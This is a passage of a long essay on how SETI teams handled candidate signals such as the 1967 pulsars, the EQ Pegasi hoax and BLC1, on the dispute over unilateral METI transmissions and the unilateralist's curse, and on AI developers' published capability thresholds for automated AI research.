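| EQ Pegasi, 1998 | A private email list | About three weeks | By 3 November 1998 | A hoax |
| BLC1, found in 2020 | The Breakthrough Listen team | About a year | December 2020, ten months before the explanation | Radio interference |

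### Little green men in Cambridge

In July 1967, radio astronomers at the University of Cambridge began observing with a new telescope, two hectares of wires strung between wooden poles. In August Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student, noticed some "scruff" on its paper charts. It appeared only intermittently, but always when the same part of the sky was passing over, which pointed to a source among the stars. The group installed a faster recorder, and around 28 November it caught a series of short pulses 1.3 seconds apart. In *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars*, Penny (2013) reconstructs the following weeks from letters, interviews and the participants' later recollections.

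Some of the group had been jokingly calling the source "little green men" since September. In December they found that each pulse occupied a narrow band of frequencies and swept downwards, much like a military radar, and that the source had to be smaller than about 5,000 kilometres. Bell's supervisor, Antony Hewish, mentioned it over lunch to the geophysicist Edward Bullard, who took the alien explanation seriously, and Hewish decided he had to as well. If the transmitter was on a planet, it would move towards and away from us as the planet orbited its star, and the pulses would arrive slightly early and then slightly late. Hewish began timing the pulses on about 11 December and kept quiet while he waited for the result.

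On 21 December Hewish discussed with Martin Ryle, the head of the observatory, what to do if the source proved intelligent. Hewish recalled that they planned to inform the Royal Society, Britain's national academy, and have the matter "handled nationally", because it was too big to deal with alone. Ryle, half joking, suggested burning the records. If the news got out, he said, people would want to send a signal back, and the aliens might be looking for a planet to occupy. The two men had raised the main questions that the later Declaration addressed, though the Declaration would have sent them to the United Nations.

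Bell, now Jocelyn Bell Burnell, disputes much of this. She told Penny that the alien idea was always a joke, that the meeting was only about how to publish, and that talk of keeping the discovery secret was a recent addition. But Ryle suggested in a 1971 talk that "perhaps we should burn our own records". That doesn't prove he said it in 1967, but talk of secrecy is clearly not recent. In a letter of 9 February 1968, he still listed intelligent beings as one of two possible explanations before discounting them. Penny concludes that the leaders took the alien idea seriously for about three weeks and didn't share their thinking with everyone else.

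On the evening of the meeting, Bell found a second source in another part of the sky. Hewish's timings showed no sign that the signal came from an orbiting planet, and a colleague worked out that thin gas between the stars would produce the sweep in frequency. By the first week of January the group had abandoned the alien explanation. Hewish then thought of neutron stars, the collapsed cores of dead stars, and the group announced the discovery at a seminar on 20 February. Penny notes that the evidence didn't rule out aliens, because they could have put a transmitter far from any star, and several sources could have meant several civilizations. But a natural explanation now accounted for everything the group had observed.

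The group mostly kept the secret. Malcolm Longair, who had the office next to Hewish's, knew nothing until the seminar, but a research student heard about the little green men because one of those sworn to secrecy "wasn't very good at keeping his oath". Penny thinks SETI groups should plan to keep their own candidates quiet in the same way. His own evidence gives them little reason to, because when Hewish and Ryle told reporters about the discarded alien theory, the press enjoyed it and nobody panicked. Secrecy would also be hard now, with email and social media.

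### A call from the *New York Times*

One evening in June 1997, a SETI Institute team using a 140-foot antenna at Green Bank, West Virginia, picked up a narrowband signal. For hours, it disappeared whenever they turned the antenna away from the target star and returned when they turned it back. Shostak described the night in Smithsonian magazine's *Aliens on Line 1*. Jill Tarter was at the controls in West Virginia, while about half a dozen colleagues watched the data in California.

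The team normally checked its signals with a second antenna in Georgia, but it had been out of action for a few days. When the star set, they considered asking a telescope in Europe or Australia to take over, but they weren't confident enough in the signal to do so. Some of them used the break to read the 1989 Declaration.

Mid-morning the next day, a science reporter from the *New York Times* rang Shostak to ask about "the signal". Shostak said that they were checking a promising candidate and asked him to call back in three hours. A television crew also happened to be in the control room. By the time the reporter was due to call back, another member of the team, John Dreher, had traced the signal to SOHO, a satellite that studies the Sun. In *Contact*, an article for Space.com, Shostak adds that SOHO's transmissions were bouncing around the telescope's steelwork, which probably explains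 why the signal vanished when the antenna moved.

Shostak concluded that the protocols "aren't particularly useful in real life". He argued that astronomers would check a signal without being told to, and that the news will get out whatever the rules say. He also saw no hurry to reply, since the senders may be hundreds or thousands of light-years away. He is right about that night, when the team never got past the first step. But distance would not stop someone else with a transmitter from replying without waiting for a consultation.

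He also noticed that nobody from the Pentagon or the White House had called. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2010) quotes the physicist Paul Davies, who then chaired the Academy's post-detection group, as writing that governments seemed "completely indifferent" despite several hoaxes and false alarms. This is weak evidence against Wisian's fear of a military seizure, though no government has yet had a confirmed signal to seize.

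### An anonymous member of the list

The SETI League ran a private email list where members helped one another verify signals. In October 1998 someone broke into it and claimed to have picked up an alien signal from EQ Pegasi, a nearby double star. He said he had used his employer's ten-metre satellite dish after hours and would lose his job if he gave his name. He attached images of exactly the kind of signal the members were looking for. They spent three weeks testing the claim, according to *Anatomy of a SETI Hoax* (1999) by Paul Shuch, then the League's executive director.

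The sender had made the images with Paint Shop Pro, a graphics program. He was found out because he alone reported a strong signal that repeated day after day, while dozens of radio astronomers around the world looked and found nothing. By then the press had already run the story. Skeptoid (2012) reports that the BBC withdrew its version on 3 November and called the signal a hoax. The hoaxer, who by then was signing himself Paul Dore, announced a press conference for the next day, cancelled it, and then sent a last email claiming that government agents had visited him. *SETI Sneak Attack* (Shuch, 2003) reports that a real Paul Dore had meanwhile come forward with convincing evidence that someone had stolen his identity.

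When the League said that the signal was fake, tabloids suggested a government cover-up. The League had adopted its own detection rules less than a year earlier, and its members seem to have kept to them. Two English amateurs had earlier found an odd signal and sent their data to Shuch instead of the newspapers. A radio astronomer later recognised the source as a classified US Navy satellite. The hoaxer, however, had never agreed to the rules. Afterwards the League restricted the list to registered stations whose operators it had verified. *How to respond to a SETI detection* similarly recommends that observatories search their own security logs for an intruder before asking anyone else to look for the signal.

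### A tone from the direction of Proxima Centauri

On 29 April 2019, astronomers were using the 64-metre Parkes telescope in Australia to watch Proxima Centauri, the star nearest to the Sun, for flares. Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded $100 million SETI project, recorded the same observations for its own use. Nobody searched the recordings for more than a year. Shane Smith, an undergraduate intern who started in June 2020, noticed a strange signal in late October, 18 months after the telescope picked it up. He told his supervisor, Danny Price, who posted it on the project's Slack channel. The team named it BLC1, for "Breakthrough Listen candidate 1".

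News of BLC1 soon spread further. *On Astronomical Accidents, and the Proxima Centauri 'Signal' that Wasn't* (Centauri Dreams, 2024) recounts how its writer heard about it in a late-night call from a friend who worked on a sister project. On 18 December *The Guardian* published the story, quoting an anonymous person in astronomy who called BLC1 "the first serious candidate since the 'Wow! signal'" (reposted in Slashdot's *Scientists Looking for Aliens Investigate Radio Beam 'From Nearby Star'*, 2020). Team members then gave two interviews and, Astronomy magazine reported, said nothing more after that. Outsiders had to wait until October 2021 for a scientific paper.

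*A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (Smith, Price and colleagues, 2021) describes the search that found the signal BLC1. The search software logged 4,172,702 narrowband signals during 26 hours of observation. Of these, 5,160 appeared in more than one observation of Proxima Centauri but not when the telescope pointed elsewhere, and only BLC1 remained after closer inspection. It was less than 4 hertz wide, stayed near 982 megahertz for about five hours, and drifted slowly upwards. It had no modulation, and therefore no detectable message.

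### How the team ruled it out

The second paper, *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021), describes the tests. The equipment had worked normally, and Australia had no registered transmitter at that frequency. The team then re-examined the observations in which BLC1 was supposed to be absent. These lasted five minutes instead of thirty, and the telescope pointed at objects with radio noise of their own, so a signal of the same strength would have stood out only a third as well, though still enough for the team to detect BLC1. They found only one faint trace, which didn't drift, and judged it inconclusive.

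The researchers next considered whether BLC1 came from a moving transmitter. A car or aircraft fast enough to produce the signal's frequency drift would have moved out of range long before the five-hour signal ended, and a slower one would have produced too little drift. No known satellite or space probe matched the signal. An asteroid had passed within a degree of Proxima Centauri in the sky that day, but a transmitter on it would have produced drift in the opposite direction. BLC1 also lacked the drift that the Earth's rotation should have given a steady signal from Proxima Centauri. That did not rule out the star as the source, because a planet's motion or a deliberate adjustment by the sender could have produced almost any drift.

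The team observed the star again in November 2020 and in January and April 2021, and found nothing. The April observations used the same equipment at the same hours of the day. That didn't settle the matter either, because a transmitter could have been switched off.

The team searched about 7,000 older observations and found five fainter signals near 982 megahertz on other days. Three of them were clearly still there when the telescope pointed elsewhere. The team then searched the original recording for signals at other frequencies that had drifted in proportion to BLC1 at the same time. They found 36, and another 27 that drifted down where BLC1 drifted up. All 63 appeared whichever way the telescope pointed, so they came from Earth. The software had found them at the start and discarded them for that reason.

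Three of the lookalikes were separated from BLC1 by whole multiples of 2.000004 megahertz. Many electronic devices keep time with a clock oscillator, a component that vibrates at a fixed rate, and 2 megahertz is a common rate. When signals mix in a circuit, they create new ones at the sums and differences of their frequencies. If one of the original signals drifts upwards, the sums drift upwards too, but subtracting it from a steady signal produces one that drifts downwards, which accounts for the mirror images. Mixing also explains how a signal could appear in a band reserved for aircraft without anyone transmitting there. Two of the three lookalikes turned up again in four of the five older recordings that had a faint signal near 982 megahertz, but were almost entirely absent from a month of recordings without such a signal.

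BLC1 seemed to appear when the telescope pointed at the star and disappear when it pointed away. Sheikh and colleagues explain that the interference may have produced hundreds of such signals, all varying in strength. The software searched for a signal that was present only when the telescope faced the star, and among so many it found one whose fading happened to match.

Nobody has found the device responsible. In Scientific American's *A Mysterious ‘Alien Beacon’ Was Actually a False Alarm*, Sheikh said it may have been faulty equipment that someone later repaired or switched off. The team suspects it was within a few hundred kilometres of Parkes. Even without the device, the case against an alien origin is strong, because an alien signal would be unlikely to fit so precisely into a family of signals from Earth by chance.

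The team turned its tests into a checklist of ten steps. Earlier searches had relied mainly on observing the target again. Sheikh and colleagues also recommend observing from two sites at once where possible. Parkes and the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa can observe Proxima Centauri together for about four and a half hours at a time, and nearby interference at one would not reach the other.

### How excited should anyone be?

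Astronomers already had a tool for telling the public how much a signal like BLC1 mattered. Iván Almár and Jill Tarter presented the Rio Scale in Rio de Janeiro in 2000, and a hoax had prompted it, according to StarDate's *Rio Scale*. A signal's score, from 0 to 10, is its importance if real multiplied by the probability that it is real. *Rio 2.0* (Forgan, Wright and colleagues, 2018) revised the scale because the old version tended to rate signals too highly.

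The formula is R = Q × δ. The importance, Q, depends on how far away the source is, whether we could communicate with it, and whether the senders know about us. The credibility, δ, is the probability that the signal comes from aliens. Users who can't estimate δ directly answer three sets of questions, each worth up to 10 points: whether the phenomenon is real and open to study (A), whether the instrument could have caused it (B), and whether nature or people could have caused it (C). These give a score J = A + B + C − 20, and δ = 10^((J − 10)/2). A J of 10 means certainty, and each two-point drop divides the probability by ten.

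Sheikh and colleagues gave BLC1 a Q of 7. The questionnaire produces that score for a source that is as near as the closest star (3 points), that we could answer within 20 years (3), and whose senders might know of us (1). After the analysis, they scored A, B and C as 6, 8 and 1. These add up to 15, which is below 20, so J counts as 0 on the scale.

We can work out a score from before the analysis using a December 2020 interview. Pete Worden, who ran the Breakthrough Initiatives, told Scientific American (*Alien Hunters Discover Mysterious Signal from Proxima Centauri*) that he was about 99.9% sure the signal had a human cause, which leaves at most about 0.1% for aliens.

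| | December 2020 | After the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, Q | 7 | 7 |
| Credibility, δ | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Credibility score, J | 4 | 0 |
| Rio score, R = Q × δ | 0.007 | 0.00007 |

Both Rio scores round to zero, so the most promising signal Breakthrough Listen had found looks the same as no signal. Sheikh and colleagues complain about this and suggest a logarithmic scale. But J is already logarithmic, and it did reflect the change. Forgan and colleagues advise publishing J along with R. Their description of a J between 1 and 4 includes "no press interest warranted", but the press evidently took an interest anyway.

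The original scale had the opposite fault. On 7 December 2002, a stranger emailed the SETI League to report a signal picked up at Pearl Harbor. Shuch scored it at 1, and raised the score to 2 when the man answered his questions helpfully. Shuch then got a 4 by assuming, at a colleague's suggestion, that everything in the emails was true. But the man gave the source's position far more precisely than his dish could have measured it, and from Hawaii that spot had been on the horizon. The score fell to 0. Shuch thought the episode had validated the scale, but the 4 measured only how good the hoaxer's story was.

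*The Loeb Scale* (Eldadi et al., 2025) proposes a similar scale for objects that enter the solar system from elsewhere, but *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) calls such a scale premature.

### What held and what leaked

Verification worked in all four cases. The people who most wanted a discovery looked for reasons to doubt it and found them, and none of them announced aliens before checking. The Breakthrough Listen team also published its data and code so others could check its conclusion. But these cases can only show that astronomers are good at rejecting false signals, because nobody would know if they had ever rejected a real one.

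Confirmation by a second observatory, the Declaration's main safeguard, exposed the EQ Pegasi hoax but was unavailable in two other cases. At Green Bank the second antenna was broken, and nobody noticed BLC1 until it was too late for another telescope to detect it. In both cases the team explained the signal by identifying its human source or recognising its pattern. That method would not work for a real signal that appeared only once, which would probably remain unexplained and unconfirmed, like the Wow! signal.

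Researchers kept a signal confidential only in 1967, when there were no rules and the group was close-knit. In every later case, outsiders found out before the researchers had finished. The 2010 Declaration, which was current when BLC1 leaked, called for "no premature disclosures", but whoever spoke to *The Guardian* may never have signed it. The leak did little damage, partly because the team said at once that the cause was almost certainly human. Still, the public knew about the signal for ten months before a paper on it appeared. If the team had published the data immediately, as Forgan and Scholz propose, outsiders could have searched it for lookalike signals during that time.

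The press also printed the star and the frequency within two months after the signal was found, while the team was still checking it and nobody had yet called it a discovery. Anyone with a suitable dish could then have listened in. Turchin would have a few trustees keep these details secret.

No case tested the rule against replying, because none produced a confirmed signal. The cases also didn't test what people would do with a harmful message, since neither the pulsars nor BLC1 contained any message. The closest case was in 1998, when League members examined files that an intruder had sent to their list. Shuch pointed out at the time that a hacker was more likely to plant a virus than to discover aliens.

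## Sending without consultation: messages to the stars

Several groups have sent messages to places where nobody had detected a signal. Because nobody has yet had a signal to answer, these METI transmissions are the closest thing to a test of whether people with a transmitter will follow the norm of consulting the rest of the world first.

### Who sent what

In 1974 Frank Drake used the Arecibo telescope to send a message towards M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. Drake directed the centre that ran the telescope for Cornell University. About four people wrote the message, according to *SETI and Democracy* (Hatfield and Trueblood, 2020). Martin Ryle, who had talked of burning the pulsar records in 1967, protested that it was dangerous to reveal our position. This message was fairly safe because a reply from M13 could not arrive for about 50,000 years, but Ryle's objection also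 applied to any later message.

Those later messages went to much nearer stars, and many were sent from a radar dish at Evpatoria in Crimea. The first, Cosmic Call, was a radio message that grew out of a commercial plan by Team Encounter, a Texas firm, to launch a solar sail carrying its supporters' messages, photographs and DNA. The physicists Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas wrote a mathematical primer for the message. Alexander Zaitsev of the Russian Academy of Sciences, who used the dish to study planets and asteroids, agreed to oversee the transmission. Centauri Dreams puts the cost at about $100,000, much of it from small donations.

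Ukraine's space agency stopped the project in 1999, after the message had gone to the first of four stars. Zaitsev recalled that press coverage had alarmed officials, who had also heard that the transmissions were very dangerous and that American deep-space stations had refused to send them. He hurried to Kyiv to reassure them, and the agency let the transmissions resume on 30 June.

| Year | Transmitter | Target | Who wrote the message | Who could have stopped it |
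|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Arecibo, Puerto Rico | M13 | Drake and a few colleagues | Cornell University |
| 1999 and 2003 | Evpatoria, Crimea | Nine stars | Dutil, Dumas and members of the public | Ukraine's space agency |
| 2008 | Evpatoria, Crimea | The planet Gliese 581 c | Users of the social network Bebo | Ukraine's space agency |
| 2017 | Near Tromsø, Norway | Luyten's Star | Musicians and scientists | EISCAT, the radar's operator |

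Half a million people on Bebo took part in choosing the contents of the 2008 message, but the organisers had already decided to send one. METI International, led by Douglas Vakoch, formerly of the SETI Institute, sent the 2017 message with a Barcelona music festival. EISCAT, a scientific association that studies the upper atmosphere, let them use its radar. The message was aimed at Luyten's Star, about 12 light-years away, so a reply could arrive in the early 2040s.

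In 2022, two more teams announced plans to send messages, one of them from FAST, as EastMojo's *Anybody out there* (2022) reported. In every case in the table, whoever ran the transmitter decided whether to send, and no international body took part.

### The draft of 1995

The SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics had tried to create such a procedure. The Academy's *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995) proposed that the UN's space committee hold consultations open to all interested states and aim for a consensus. The General Assembly would then consider deciding whether to send a message and what to put in it. Any message would go out on behalf of all humankind, and the public would see it beforehand.

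The draft's one prohibition was that states should not transmit before consultations or cooperate with anyone else's attempt that ignored the principles. If a private group had asked Ukraine's space agency for a transmitter, only the agency would have broken a rule, by providing it. This was a sensible way to reach amateurs, because in the 1990s they could hardly transmit to the stars without borrowing an institution's dish.

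Garrett and colleagues describe the draft as being about replies, but its text covers any communication. The accompanying position paper, the International Academy of Astronautics' *A Decision Process for Examining the Possibility of Sending Communications*, states that proposals to attract the attention of undetected civilizations "raise essentially the same question" as proposals to answer a detected one.

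In September 1996 the Academy sent the position paper to the 63 nations on the UN's space committee. Only a member government could put the subject on the agenda, and none did. Michaud, the former diplomat who led the drafting, wrote in *Policy Issues on Communication with ETI* (1998) that some governments had shown interest but that each apparently wanted another to go first. He did not expect quick results, and the position paper had predicted that the UN would pay little attention before a detection.

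The draft would not have been binding even if the UN had adopted it. The drafters hoped a declaration of principles might lead to something stronger, as an earlier one had led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. By 2005, however, their colleagues no longer supported all of the draft.

### The dispute over unprompted messages

Seth Shostak, who by then chaired the SETI group of the International Academy of Astronautics, described the change in the *IAA Study Group Status Report* of September 2006. Many members thought the call for consultation before any transmission was "both an unenforceable and undesirable statement", because it would require SETI researchers to discourage the rest of the world from doing something legal. In a straw poll held over many months, members overwhelmingly preferred to limit the draft to replies. Those present at the group's meeting in Fukuoka, Japan, in October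 2005 voted unanimously to do so.

David Brin, a science-fiction writer and astronomer who had helped draft the first declaration, gives a different account in *Shouting At the Cosmos*. He writes that Shostak and several others abruptly turned against a draft that was almost ready, and that they answered few questions. Both accounts could be true, since a poll can last for months with little debate. Brin mentions only brief email exchanges among fewer than a dozen people.

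Centauri Dreams reported that the group deleted the wording on consultation from Michaud's draft at its next annual meeting, in Valencia in October 2006. The group also voted to set up a subcommittee to organise an international conference on METI. More than six years later, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Subcommittees (In Formation)* still listed no chair or members for it. Shostak denied that anyone had tried to discourage open debate and asked, "Who are we to tell the rest of the world how to behave?"

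Michaud and John Billingham resigned in 2007. Billingham had led NASA's SETI programme and chaired the Academy's committee when it sent the draft to governments. Michaud later wrote that the differences over unprompted transmissions had "proved unbridgeable". Zaitsev noted that only five of the group's 43 members had attended that year's meeting.

Shostak was right that the group couldn't enforce a rule on METI, but it kept its rule on replies, which it couldn't enforce either. His better argument is that SETI researchers have some claim to set terms for what follows their own discovery, but much less claim to regulate strangers. Brin answers that the draft only asked people to hold back until they had discussed their plans. The group could easily have asked, although doing so would have implied that METI was dangerous, which many members did not believe.

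Under the 2026 Declaration, researchers are asked not to transmit to a star once they have confirmed a signal from it. The Declaration does not cover METI, however, so the request would not apply to the same transmission sent a week before. John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, sees no conceivable logic in this distinction. I think there is some logic in it, because a reply goes to somebody who certainly exists, whereas most unprompted messages will probably reach nobody. But anyone who transmits in the hope of being heard still has to take seriously what might happen if somebody hears the message.

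### Is it too late to be quiet?

METI's defenders often argue, mostly wrongly, that television and radio have already given us away. Ordinary broadcasts spread out in all directions, and Brin, citing an earlier paper by Shostak, writes that they fall below the background noise within a few light-years. A receiver would have to be gigantic to pick them up from farther away. The 1999 message, by contrast, went out in a beam that someone might detect 70 light-years away.

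Zaitsev had a better version of the argument. Astronomers bounce powerful radar beams off planets and asteroids, and whatever misses the target continues into space. He argued that these routine observations were more dangerous than METI, if either was dangerous at all. Gertz (2016), in *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI*, replies that such beams are narrow and rarely used, and that nobody aims them at nearby stars. Still, he wants powerful radars to pause when their target passes in front of a star within 1,000 light-years or crosses the plane of the Milky Way. Restricting radar as well removes the inconsistency Zaitsev had found in his opponents' position.

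Zaitsev also pointed out that if every civilization only listens, none will ever hear anything. *Advantages of Active SETI*, a 2005 conference abstract, suggests that other civilizations may have a policy of staying silent until asked to speak. In that case, decades of listening would be wasted, and one message might end the silence. The abstract adds that a message could be useful to its recipients even if humanity died out before they answered, because they would learn something from it about how long civilizations like ours last.

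Brin draws the opposite conclusion from the silence. If older and wiser civilizations have chosen not to transmit, he suggests, they may know something we don't, and we should copy them for a while. Neither inference is strong, because the silence could mean that nobody is there.

Gertz's main argument is that any civilization we reach would probably be far more advanced than ours and able to destroy us if it wanted to. We have been able to send and receive signals between the stars for less than a century, so another civilization is very unlikely to be at the same early stage. He admits that we know nothing about what it would want and that nobody can measure the risk, but he would still make it a crime to deliberately send any signal to the stars stronger than our ordinary leakage.

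Gertz also thinks the Outer Space Treaty already forbids METI, because Article IX requires international consultation before a harmful experiment. This stretches the text, since Article IX is about activities in outer space that might interfere with other countries' activities there. Gertz concedes that the treaty doesn't explicitly cover transmissions from the ground.

Others ask for less than a ban. In February 2015, during a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a group of SETI experts and others called for a "worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion" before anyone sends a message. The signatories included Brin, Michaud, the physicist Paul Davies and the businessman Elon Musk. Vakoch prefers peer review, with publicly funded observatories judging METI proposals as they already judge competing requests for telescope time.

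Peer review would at least give the decision to someone other than the sender. But the reviewers would be astronomers, who are experts at judging whether an experiment will produce knowledge but have no special ability to decide what risks other people should accept. METI might also be a poor experiment because, as a reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out, nobody could tell a message that was ignored from one that reached no one.

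### The most optimistic sender decides

METI gives reason to worry even if everyone involved is careful and well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some action alone, and all of them want only the common good. Each member estimates the action's value with some error. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the member with the highest estimate decides for the group, even if all the others think the action is a mistake.

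Suppose sending a message would do more harm than good, and each of *N* possible senders has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it worthwhile and transmitting. The chance that at least one transmits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula as for the hundred laboratories running an alien program. With 20 senders and a 5% chance of error each, that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

| Independent senders, each 5% likely to misjudge | Chance that at least one transmits |
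|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

The number of senders therefore matters as much as their judgement. Michaud wrote in the 1990s that few people had access to a strong enough transmitter. But the planetary scientist David Grinspoon, quoted by Centauri Dreams, expected there might one day be a would-be sender "in every neighborhood".

The calculation assumes independent errors, which is doubtful for METI because the people involved read the same papers and attend the same conferences. If they all shared the same error, the chance would stay at 5% however many there were. The true figure for 20 senders is probably between 5% and 64%. The formula also applies only if sending is a mistake. If sending is a good idea, more possible senders make it more likely that someone will do it.

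Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The simplest is for the possible senders to share their evidence and reasoning, which is roughly what Brin and the 2015 signatories want. This may fail if they still disagree afterward, or if they don't know who the other senders are.

A second remedy needs no communication between senders. Each sender should ask what the message would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably, because their own decision makes a difference only in that case. Sensible bidders at an auction likewise bid less than they think an item is worth, since the winner is usually the person who overestimated it most. In the paper's model, where a typical error is 1, a lone actor should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above 0. That threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two possible actors and to 1 for each of four.

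The remaining remedy is for members to follow the group's decision, even when they are sure it is wrong. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Members can defer to an existing law or institution, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve.

Deferring to national authorities doesn't work well for METI. Bostrom and colleagues warn that when each country decides separately, the most willing country decides for all of them. Cosmic Call may be an example, if American stations did refuse a message that Ukraine then sent.

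The 1995 draft would have moved the decision to the UN, but its call for consensus would have created the opposite problem. When any member can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides. Suppose a message would do good, and each of the 63 countries that received the draft had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one would block it would then be 96%. A majority vote avoids both problems. If 20 voters each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that more than half are wrong is about one in two billion.

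### Putting it to a vote

Hatfield, an astrophysicist, and Trueblood, a legal scholar, both at Oxford, studied how humanity might decide how to answer a message. They compared decisions by scientists, elected politicians, a referendum and a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen at random to reflect the population. They concluded that none of these would be enough alone. Scientists have expertise but no mandate to make political choices for everyone. Politicians have a mandate, but some countries' mandates are much more democratic than others'. A referendum depends on who writes the question, while a citizens' assembly is practical but involves few people. They admitted that a worldwide vote would be difficult, but more than 614 million people voted in India's 2019 election.

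Hatfield and Trueblood also commissioned a survey of 2,000 UK adults in September 2019. Asked how humanity should decide its response to a clear message from a distant planet, 39% chose a team of scientists, 15% elected representatives, 11% a planet-wide referendum and 11% a citizens' assembly, while 23% didn't know. The most popular choice was the kind of small expert group that METI's critics consider unfit to decide. But respondents had to pick one method, and when Hatfield and Trueblood talked to people in person, most wanted a mixture.

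In one poll, 56% said they would vote to make contact if there were a referendum, and 13% said they would vote against. An earlier YouGov poll, in 2015, used different wording and found a much narrower margin, 46% to 33%. Both polls covered only the UK, but they suggest that METI's supporters might win a public consultation, even though some of them resist holding one.

### When acting alone is right

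Bostrom and colleagues note, as an objection to their own advice, that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of the others who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong, so he would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result.

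They reply that people may remember the lone actors who succeeded and forget those who did harm, such as the landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. They also suggest that the imaginary vote could include everyone affected, and many outsiders might have wanted Ellsberg to publish. This second reply makes the principle less useful, because anyone who expects to lose one vote can imagine another with different voters. But a vote that includes everyone affected does fit METI, where only a few people can transmit and everybody on Earth is affected.

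Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the mathematics of the curse but thinks society usually copes with it. A researcher who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because later trials exist to catch the mistake. He thinks the curse matters most where no such check exists, as with very rare disasters, weak regulation or new technology. A METI message can't be recalled, so there is no later stage to catch an error. Armstrong gives future artificial intelligence as an example of a field with all three problems.

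## AI developers' capability thresholds and promised responses

Like METI's senders, any AI developer can act alone, and everyone else has to live with the result. But the largest developers have published rules about when they will add safeguards or stop.

### If-then commitments

Anthropic published the first such rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and later at Anthropic, popularised the term "if-then commitments" for these rules in a September 2024 paper. Under such a commitment, if a model reaches a stated ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay. One of his examples was a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People can agree on what to do if such a model arrives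 even if they disagree about when or whether it will. Anthropic now uses the term for its own policy, according to Learn Anthropic's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, written down in advance, at which a developer promises particular safeguards or a halt. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with policies that set such thresholds, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

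According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with one that depends partly on what its competitors do.

### One danger, three rules

All three companies have a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Such a system could help build a better one, which could build a better one still. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human help. It says this is not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The threshold also matters for every other danger, because faster progress would leave less time to prepare.

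Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets a capability threshold that can be crossed in two ways. Either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably in part because of the automation of research. The company counts a doubling of the pace as dramatic.

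Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. It is Critical if it can do AI research entirely by itself. The evidence for that would be either a superhuman research agent or a generation of improvement arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company had not worked out what those safeguards would be. OpenAI's own rule is to halt development at Critical until it has done so.

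Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 likewise had two levels for AI research. A model reached one if people had used it to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the other if it could replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at a comparable cost. The company then has to make a safety case, a written argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. ConductAtlas reports that a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release. Google DeepMind also extended its reviews to large deployments inside the company, according to AI for Less Suffering, because a model that does research can be dangerous before customers use it.

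Google DeepMind's current framework is *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judges it an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI could replace all its researchers, or the pace of progress doubles | Critical: fully automated research, or about five times the 2024 pace | Substantial acceleration, or AI could replace a research team |
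| Who tests | Its own staff, with outside review in some cases | Its own staff | Its own staff, with outsiders "where required or appropriate" |
| Promised response | Security research, monitoring, published risk reports | Safeguards during development, not yet specified | Tighter security and an approved safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Its leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
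| Who can amend | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its leadership, on the same group's advice | The company |

(The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body that Anthropic set up to represent interests other than its shareholders'.)

The companies' thresholds differ widely. A company whose progress had doubled would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but would be well short of OpenAI's Critical level. Nobody could say whether it had crossed Google's, which uses the word "substantially" without giving a number. So an announcement that one company has met its threshold reveals little about whether another has met its own.

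### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of progress in one year. If computing power grows threefold in a normal year and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double the pace would then bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

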